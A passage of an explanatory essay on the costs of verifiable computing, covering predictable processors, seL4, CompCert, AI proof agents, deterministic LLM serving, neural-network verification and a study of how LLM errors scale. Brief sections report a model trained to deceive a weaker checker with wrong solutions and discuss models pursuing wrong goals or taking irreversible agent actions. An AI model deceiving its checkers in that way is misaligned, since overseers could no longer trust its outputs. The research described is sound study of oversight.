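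Designers can build processors without such anomalies. In 2018 Sebastian Hahn and Jan Reineke described SIC, a core that handles instructions strictly in order, and proved that it has none. It was only 6% to 7% slower than a conventional in-order core, and timing analysis was orders of magnitude faster. But phones and servers mostly use out-of-order cores, which are usually much faster than either in-order design, so replacing one with SIC would cause a slowdown of far more than 7%.

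Most neural networks do the same sequence of arithmetic whatever the input, so they have less need for guesswork in hardware. In 2020 the chip company Groq described a neural-network processor with no caches, in which the compiler sets in advance when every operation will happen. Groq reported that the chip ran a standard image-recognition network, one image at a time, about four times as fast as the graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI chips of the day. Groq chose a task that suits its chip, but predictable timing didn't make the chip slow at that task.

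### Randomized caches

A slight change in where a program's data sit in memory can make blocks of data repeatedly evict each other from the cache, so that nearly every read is a miss. In 2009 Quiñones, Berger, Bernat and Cazorla called these cases "cache risk patterns" and studied caches that choose at random which block to evict. With random eviction, an unlucky layout is less likely to cause repeated misses. Engineers could also replace the absolute bound on running time with a statistical one, such as a time that the program exceeds with a probability of at most 10<sup>−12</sup>.

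Reineke (2014), in *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems*, compared random eviction with a deterministic rule that evicts the block that has gone unused for longest. Under the deterministic rule, a cache that holds k blocks is certain to still hold a given block if the program has read fewer than k different blocks since it last read that one. Random eviction gives only a probability. If there have been r reads in between, and r is less than k, the block is still there with a probability of at least

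$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{r}.$$

With k = 8 and r = 4, that is 59%, whereas the deterministic rule guarantees a hit. If r is 8 or more, the simple analysis guarantees nothing. In one of Reineke's examples, a program with a short inner loop reads only three different blocks between two uses of an instruction, but reads them up to 2,001 times. Unlike random eviction, the deterministic rule guarantees a hit there.

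Analysts usually multiply the probabilities of individual hits as if hits were independent, which can also give wrong results. Suppose a cache holds two blocks and a program reads a, b, c, a, b, c. The formula for single reads gives each of the last three a one-in-four chance of a hit, and multiplying these gives a 1-in-64 chance that all three are hits. That can't happen, because the first read of c evicts either a or b.

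Some designs also randomly choose where in the cache each block may go and keep that choice for the whole run. Reineke imagines a program that alternates between reading two blocks in a cache with a million places. In one run out of a million, both blocks get the same place and every read is a miss. An engineer who times 10,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of seeing such a run, yet one is a million times as likely as a certification limit of 10<sup>−12</sup> would allow.

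Random eviction performs better on some programs. For example, the deterministic rule misses every time if a program cycles through k + 1 blocks. Abella, Quiñones, Cazorla and others replied to Reineke in 2015, accepting that the concerns were valid but arguing that random timing makes this kind of statistical analysis possible. Reineke's examples show that an engineer who adds randomness still has to prove how the probabilities combine in the hardware. Timing more runs cannot replace this proof when the certificate concerns events too rare to observe.

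### Verified and unverified software

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small kernel, finished a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Programs on a small kernel constantly exchange messages through it, so message speed is the usual measure of its performance. According to seL4's *Performance* page, the aim was to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time.

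On one ARM processor, the message routine took 224 cycles before it was verified. The proof work exposed a few rare errors, and the checks that fixed them raised the figure to 259. More tuning brought the verified routine down to 227, which was 21% more than the 188 cycles of the developers' best unverified version. OKL4, a kernel without such a proof, took 206. The developers saw no fundamental reason why they couldn't verify the remaining optimizations. But the fastest code changes with each generation of processors, and proving it again each time takes a lot of work.

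Those figures date from 2014. In November 2026, a call to another program through seL4 took between 0.2 and 0.5 microseconds on five kinds of processor. The project says seL4 outperforms other microkernels by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks, though it acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce.

Code that can stop halfway is hard to reason about, so seL4's designers let interrupts break into the kernel's work at only a few points, and an urgent signal may have to wait. The developers estimated that they could cut the bound on this wait from 481 microseconds to about 60 if they did not have to prove the kernel correct. This is a real tradeoff between speed and verifiability, although it exists because the proof is laborious, not because a theorem requires it.

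Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, including about nine spent on general methods and tools. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports roughly 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

The loss of speed is smaller with CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behavior. Xavier Leroy, who led its development, reported in 2009 that its compiled programs were 7% slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at GCC's first level of optimization and 12% slower at its second. They were more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized programs.

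In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested had bugs, but they found none in the verified parts of CompCert in six years of processor time.

### When proof makes software faster

Amazon's cloud service checks requests against its customers' access rules more than a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the program that makes these decisions with a verified one. The new program went into use in 2024 and takes about a third as long as the old one.

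Proof can let engineers optimize more boldly because they no longer have to worry that a change will break something. For example, when one part of a program passes a list to another, a cautious programmer copies the list first in case the other part alters it. Amazon's engineers removed such copies where they had proved that nothing alters the list. They also cut redundant calculations and wrote specialized versions of general library routines. They proved each new version correct before trying it on live traffic, and never saw an optimization change a decision. seL4's developers once used a fact from their proof to shorten an optimization from about 20 lines to one.

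Amazon's engineers report similar gains in cryptography. Their verified code for RSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, produced 33% to 94% more signatures per second on the company's Graviton2 processors, depending on key length. Engineers tune such code by hand for one type of processor. Testing would miss an error that affects one input in a trillion trillion, but an attacker might find it, so it can be wise to keep the slower code unless the faster code has been proved correct.

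These comparisons favor verification. The old authorization program had been in use for about a decade, and a rewrite without proofs might have been just as fast as the verified one. In the formula for verification overhead, C is the resources used by the most efficient unchecked system, which nobody built.

The engineers also still had to test the program despite the proofs. They had left milliseconds out of dates and times to simplify the specification, and this omission changed some decisions. They found such mistakes by running the new program alongside the old one on real requests, until the two had agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> requests.

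Even a large design cost is tiny when spread over this many runs. If the project had cost $50 million, that would be less than two billionths of a dollar for each of one year's 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> decisions.

### AI provers

For a long time AI did little to reduce this labour. Earlier AI provers for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, proved only about 12% to 48% of the theorems in their tests. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) still gave an example of language models failing to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of error messages.

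By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had much better results in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They deleted the human proofs of all 4,257 fully proved lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent without internet access, to write new ones. After each failure, the agent received the exact error and could try again, up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, 79% at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time.

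An expert can need hours or days to prove one such lemma. But people had already done a large part of the work by writing the definitions and dividing the theory into lemmas. The original proofs were also public, so the model may have seen them in training, although Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) started with no proof and directed AI agents in verifying xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel not designed for verification. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. Even if both of them worked every day, that is about one person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the seL4-specific part of that kernel's correctness proof.

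The theorems differ, so the comparison is rough. The xv6 proof covers the finished machine code, several processors running at once, and power failures. It doesn't show that the system will ever respond, or that one program can't leak data to another, which seL4's developers have proved for their kernel. But xv6 allows interrupts while the kernel is running, which seL4's designers restricted to keep their proof manageable. Writing proofs by hand may therefore account for some of the speed that seL4 lost to verification.

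Keeping a proof up to date has become faster too. With seL4, a small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of xv6's code, the agents' repairs to the proof took a median of 35 minutes, although one took 12 hours. Most were mechanical, such as correcting addresses that had moved. If agents can re-verify real optimizations as quickly, there will be less reason for verified kernels to lag behind unverified ones.

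The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines for the xv6 project, or 190 for each line of the kernel. A program checks the proofs in little more than an hour, so people don't have to read them, but they do have to read the theorem's statement. The main theorem about xv6's output rests on 4,627 lines of definitions and a standard model of the processor that runs to about 21,000 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model of the whole computer with three other implementations and found 35 discrepancies, some of which were errors in the model. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but people still have to judge whether a theorem states the right property.

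### Why language models give different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, a setting at which the server always picks the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, to three significant digits, gives 1,000 because rounding removes each 4. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

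Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a model's output for the same prompt varies because of other users' requests. A server handles several requests together as a batch, and its software decides how to split up long sums according to the size of the batch, which can change the results. With few requests, it may divide each sum among several of the GPU's parallel units so that none are idle. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Many people instead attribute the variation to the parallel units finishing in a different order each time, but repeating a typical calculation on the same GPU gives exactly the same result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on a similar fix for another serving program, also describes varying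 batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

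With a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new routines. Improving one of the routines cut the time to 42 seconds, which is still 62% longer than with the usual software. The researchers said they hadn't put much effort into speed.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for a repeatable answer forced the other ten requests in its batch onto the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports that multiplying matrices in a fixed order can take up to 36.2 times as long as usual, though this is the extreme for a single operation, not a whole model.

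Both papers propose methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text with the fast routines, recomputes it in a fixed order, and keeps only the tokens that match. This suits outputs like the Feynman answers, where rounding did not change the first 102 tokens. CoRun pads and schedules batches so that the routines add numbers in a consistent order, without requiring the same order for every batch size.

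Besides batch size, an auditor would have to record the number and version of the GPUs, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that they also change a model's answers. In models that reason at length before answering, a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Once the arithmetic is repeatable, an auditor with the same kind of hardware can replay a run exactly, using the recorded seed if the temperature was above zero. At temperature zero, a single test also shows what every user who sends exactly that prompt to that system will get. But neither the replay nor the test shows how the model will answer a different prompt, and changing even one word may change the whole answer.

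### Running costs and design costs

In the table below, a slowdown of 0.10 means the checkable system takes 10% longer than the unchecked one, and a negative number means it is faster. The last column lists resources needed only once, mostly people's time.

| System | Compared with | Extra running cost | Cost of design and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC processor core | Conventional in-order core | 0.06 to 0.07 | A new core design |
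| seL4, sending a message | Best unverified version | 0.21 | 20.5 person-years for the main proof |
| seL4, bound on interrupt delay | Estimate without the need for proof | About 7 | Same proof |
| Programs compiled by CompCert | GCC, second optimization level | 0.12 | About 20 years of development |
| Amazon's authorization program | Its unverified predecessor | −0.65 | Four years of a team's work |
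| Amazon's RSA signatures | Its earlier code | −0.25 to −0.48 | Unknown |
| xv6 | xv6 before verification | Unknown | 102 days for two people with AI agents |
| Repeatable model server (2025) | Same server, usual routines | 0.62 | New routines for three operations |
| One repeatable request among eleven | Eleven ordinary requests | 1.27 for the whole batch | Same kind of routines |

Apart from the interrupt delay, none of these systems takes much more than twice as long as its unchecked counterpart. The effort of designing them has usually been a bigger burden than the slowdown, and AI is now quickly reducing that effort.

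The table doesn't show whether the overhead grows as systems become more capable, as it would under the milder form of the tradeoff. In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found that proof length in seL4 and similar projects grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement being proved. If that holds in general and AI makes each line of proof 20 times cheaper, a statement four and a half times as long would use up the saving. Engineers can limit this growth by dividing a system into parts and proving each separately, as the xv6 proof does function by function. This works when people wrote the program in parts and someone can state what each part does.

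## What it costs to prove things about neural networks

Training, not a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can say what most of them do, so a proof about the network has to start from the numbers themselves.

Most of this work concerns image classifiers and a property called local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a photo as a frog. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A robustness proof with radius 2/255 establishes that the network outputs "frog" for every image whose values are all within 2 of the original's. A photo in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, has 3,072 values, so there can be about 10<sup>2147</sup> such images even if we count only whole numbers, which is too many to test. But the proof covers only close neighbours of this photo, not other photos or the same frog upside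 down.

### Why exact verification is hard

In a ReLU network, the most common type in this research, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or 0 otherwise (the neuron is "off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find its worst case. But 300 neurons have up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off patterns, or about 10<sup>90</sup>.

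Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A single mislabelled image refutes a robustness claim and is easy to check, but finding one is hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions all hold. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>3</sub>) outputs 1 when the condition "x<sub>1</sub> is true, or x<sub>2</sub> is false, or x<sub>3</sub> is true" fails, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, and two per variable to exclude values between 0 and 1, a verifier that finds an input with no failures has solved the 3-SAT problem.

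This is a worst-case result, and small cases can be easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, in under two minutes each.

### Fast bounds and loose bounds

Interval bound propagation avoids checking each on-off pattern by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the ranges it gives can be far too wide.

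A layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose outputs are added to give y. If x lies between −1 and 1, y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. The interval method bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1 and adds the bounds, which gives an upper bound of 2 for y. No x makes both neurons output 1, but the method doesn't account for their dependence on the same input.

A second pair of neurons takes y as input and computes ReLU(2y − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2y). The sum of their outputs again stays between 0 and 1. The interval method starts from its range of 0 to 2 for y, so it bounds the first neuron by 3 and the second by 1, for a total of 4. Every further layer of this kind doubles the bound. After ten layers it is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

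A tighter method bounds each neuron's output between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives an upper bound on y of exactly 1. The same thing happens at every later layer. The method needs more computation because it tracks formulas instead of pairs of numbers. Its bounds also become looser in larger networks, because straight lines fit a bent function imperfectly.

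A verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and even the interval method gives the right answer. But each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially again. The best tools in the competition combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on GPUs.

### What certified training gives up

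The bounds on an ordinary network are usually too loose to prove anything useful, so certified training includes them in the training objective. It penalises the network whenever its bounds allow a wrong label, which pushes it towards weights that are easy to verify.

Some of this loss in accuracy comes from making the network robust, and some from making its robustness provable. Figures in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) help to separate the two. De Palma trained one network on deliberately altered images, without trying to make it verifiable, and used it to help train a second, certified network with the same architecture. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with the last column covering only the first 500 test images.

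| Radius | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under a strong attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Uncertified | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Uncertified | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The uncertified network at 2/255 is probably robust on most images, but the verifier could almost never prove it within ten minutes. Making robustness provable lowered ordinary accuracy by about 7 percentage points at the small radius and 23 at the large one. Networks trained for accuracy alone score above 95% on CIFAR-10, so training for robustness had already reduced accuracy before provability was added.

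The gap is closing at some radii but not at others. The 2021 and 2025 figures below come from a comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). The 2026 figures come from networks that Kaulen later trained for the competition.

| Year | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Proved, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Proved, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
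| 2021 | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| 2025 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

At 2/255, both figures have risen more than 13 points in five years. At 8/255, the proved share has barely changed, and better verifiers would hardly help, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images. De Palma suspects ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, where networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change do better. All these records also somewhat overstate performance, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues got worse results when they tuned on separate images.

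Nobody can calculate the verification overhead here, because no certified network has matched the accuracy of the best ordinary ones with any amount of compute. Among the systems people have built, certified networks come closest to the absolute form of the tradeoff. But the steady gains at 2/255 suggest that much of the accuracy loss comes from current training methods.

Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as we like and has interval bounds almost as tight as the exact ones. Interval bounds can therefore work in principle for any task that amounts to approximating a continuous function, but the network may be enormous and nobody knows how to train it.

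The same three researchers proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval bounds can't prove. A 2024 theorem by Baader and colleagues also covers the straight-line method. It implies that for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, bounding the neurons one at a time will sometimes give inexact results. For instance, the larger of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, the straight-line method gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Splitting into cases gives the exact answer here, so the theorem limits the fast methods and not verification in general.

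### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the stated properties, some of which covered changes to a single pixel and others slight changes to every pixel. The transformers, the type of network behind language models, were much smaller. The two that classified images had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and labelled only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

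Verifiers have improved a lot on small networks. One long-standing test uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

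A "proved" result is only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the tool that placed fourth. They want future verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as in proof-carrying code. Many tools also model networks with exact arithmetic, but real networks round their sums, so a property proved by a very small margin may not hold on the actual machine.

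Using such proofs in a working product would take a lot of computation, because each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image. The operator would have to run the verifier again for every new image a camera captures, so the work couldn't be spread over many runs, as it is when millions of runs share one proof about a kernel. A classifier needs well under a second per image, while researchers often allow a verifier up to 1,000 seconds.

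### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the network gives most often. Changing the image slightly shifts this cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the winning label's true share of the vote is at least p, no change smaller than

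$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image to estimate p at 99.9% confidence. A radius of 0.25 requires p to be at least 84%. Within that radius, every value in the image can change by about one step out of 255, or a single value can change by 63 steps. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 99.93% and the radius is 0.8. A radius of 1 would require about 218,000 copies, all with the same label. If p could be below one half, the method gives no answer.

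Verification therefore takes about 10,000 times as much computation, and smoothing also lowers accuracy. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter applied smoothing to ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Their network classified 67% of ordinary images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1, compared with about 76% for a standard network of the same design. Each certificate also has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. But smoothing works on networks of any size, because it only requires running them.

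### Shorter proofs through understanding

Neither interval bounds nor smoothing uses knowledge of how a network works. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such knowledge reduces the computation needed to verify a network. They trained very small one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower limits on how often they were right.

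The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list, which gives an exact figure. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs. A shorter proof can use the mechanism the network has learned, which is to give most weight to the largest number and copy it to the output. The prover can check these two steps separately for small groups of numbers instead of whole lists.

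Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, but the limits were tighter when the explanation behind the proof matched the network's real mechanism more closely. Understanding can therefore replace some of the computation in a proof. The unexplained remainder was mostly small, patternless irregularities in the weights. A short proof has to assume the worst about each one, and these assumptions add up even if the worst cases can never occur together, much as they do in interval bounds. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and they encountered it in a network far simpler than any useful language model.

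### Estimating behaviour from structure

Because worst-case assumptions add up so badly, some researchers no longer seek proofs. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples. In *Competing with sampling*, the Center aims to outperform random sampling. It conjectures that for every type of network and every level of precision, some such method is as accurate as sampling with no more computation, at least on average over random weights.

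A single neuron shows why this might work. If its input z follows a standard bell curve, a formula immediately gives the average of ReLU(z) as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within 1% takes about 21,000 samples.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to whole networks with random weights. Their method summarizes the neurons' joint distribution using averages, correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a bell curve, and passes this summary from layer to layer. They proved that sampling takes longer than their method by a factor proportional to the network's width when the number of layers is fixed and high precision is required. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling.

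Its advantage was even greater for rare events, which tests are most likely to miss. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random 3-SAT puzzles.

The Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Useful networks are deep, and their weights are trained rather than random. The Center has made progress with trained two-layer networks, but deeper trained networks are still an open problem.

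The Center started the challenge to find better methods, and it strongly expects the best ones to avoid sampling. In one early entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reports scoring 4.2 times better than random sampling without studying the networks' structure, by running every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs.

If ARC's research programme succeeds, it will predict a model's behaviour statistically rather than verify its properties. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. This requires a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an output is, and a formal description of the inputs the model will receive.

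### Reasoning that a weaker reader can check

Another approach is to train the network to produce answers that are easy to check, without explaining how the network works. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. A strong language model wrote solutions, with instructions either to be helpful or to convince the reader of a wrong answer. A much weaker model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the strong model was rewarded for convincing it. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately.

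The helpful model solved about 60% of the problems, whereas a model trained only to be correct solved about 80%. Kirchner's team called this difference a "legibility tax".

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model only to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that the weaker model can check. In the experiments, this removed the legibility tax. The rewriting takes extra computation, but that is easier to accept than losing a quarter of the correct answers. The earlier tax was therefore avoidable, and resulted from training one model for two goals at once.

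Checkable reasoning is weaker than an interactive proof, where a theorem limits the chance that a dishonest prover gets a false claim accepted. No such theorem limits the errors of a language model acting as checker, and the written solution may omit what led the first model to its answer.

### What reaches language models

Formal verification of entire language models has hardly begun. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every prompt. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts. A proof is feasible only for a set of prompts with a compact description, such as all those that fit a template.

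In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) enclosed the numbers that represent the synonyms of each word in a sentence in one region, so that a single calculation could cover every paraphrase made by combining them. Their verifier could not handle a full language model, so they worked on one layer at a time, checking the simplified stand-ins that researchers use to interpret it. Even after special training, only two or three of the 20 most active features in one GPT-2 stand-in provably stayed among the top 20 for every input in the region. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym, so no verifier could prove it robust to all such replacements.

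*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analysed all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 together. At a very small radius, it certified in 40% of cases that the next token would stay the same. These certificates are good evidence but not proofs, because they depend on a safety factor chosen by experiment. The researchers multiplied the method's error estimate by 2 because a factor of 1.5 had let some false certificates through.

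Today's leading models are far larger than GPT-2, and no proof about their weights covers their behaviour as a whole. Developers can still train them to write checkable solutions, or put a proven limit around them, like the cap on the infusion pump. Smoothing would need thousands of runs for each answer, and it isn't obvious what would count as a small amount of noise in a sentence, since changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning.

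Stating the property is often harder than proving it. One test in the 2026 competition concerns chatbot filters that have to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?" or requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. The verifiers had to determine whether the network gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains a sentence's known paraphrases. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs don't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, or what the chatbot does after the filter recognises the question. Nobody has yet written down "answers honestly" as a condition that a verifier could test.

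## Whether more capable AI models are harder to predict

People don't have proofs about leading language models, so they predict what these models will do mostly from what they have done before. If the tradeoff holds for such models, these predictions should become less accurate as the models become more capable.

Capability, efficiency and size (a model's number of parameters) are different, so a study can easily test the wrong one. Larger models are usually more capable, but they also use more computation per token, so comparing large models with small ones doesn't compare efficient models with wasteful ones. A direct test of the tradeoff would compare how predictable models are when they perform equally well but use different amounts of computation. Researchers have mostly varied size, task difficulty or the length of a model's reasoning instead.

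### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

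Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and we measure error with the Brier score, as in weather forecasting. The last column shows how often an observer would be right by always guessing the model's most probable answer.

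| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% | 90% |
| A 99% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% | 99% |

The model in the bottom row has the highest error-incoherence, yet its answers are very easy to predict, because error-incoherence describes only the mistakes a model still makes. The variance itself is more relevant to exact prediction. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic version of these quantities but found the same patterns with the Brier version.

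On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so part of the variance comes from different inputs rather than chance.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

The questions came from tests of graduate-level science and general knowledge, a set of real software bugs to fix, and a survey of safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models, all from 2025 and far behind today's best, were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

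On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele's team also split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer half.

This doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent, because a run may be long because the model has lost track of the problem. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Changing the budget is closer to a controlled experiment than sorting runs by length, so it gives better evidence about cause, and it suggests that allowing more reasoning makes most models slightly more consistent.

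They compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It rose because variance shrank more slowly than bias. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and a large one has 0.1 and 0.2, the large model is more accurate and more consistent, even though its error-incoherence is 67% rather than 50%.

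These models differed in training as well as size. Qwen's developers trained most of the smaller ones partly to imitate larger ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through its own reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Difficulty was also not measured independently of reasoning length, because the researchers ranked the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them.

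They avoided the training problem in a toy experiment by training their own transformers of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it consistently.

Averaging several answers is the study's clearest example of using more computation to gain predictability. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E of a single answer's and left the bias unchanged. An average of 32 answers therefore has about 3% of the variance but takes 32 times the computation. This works for questions, but an agent can't repeat and average an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's database.

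Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Tasks with clear correct answers are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They acknowledge that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate as the model improves.

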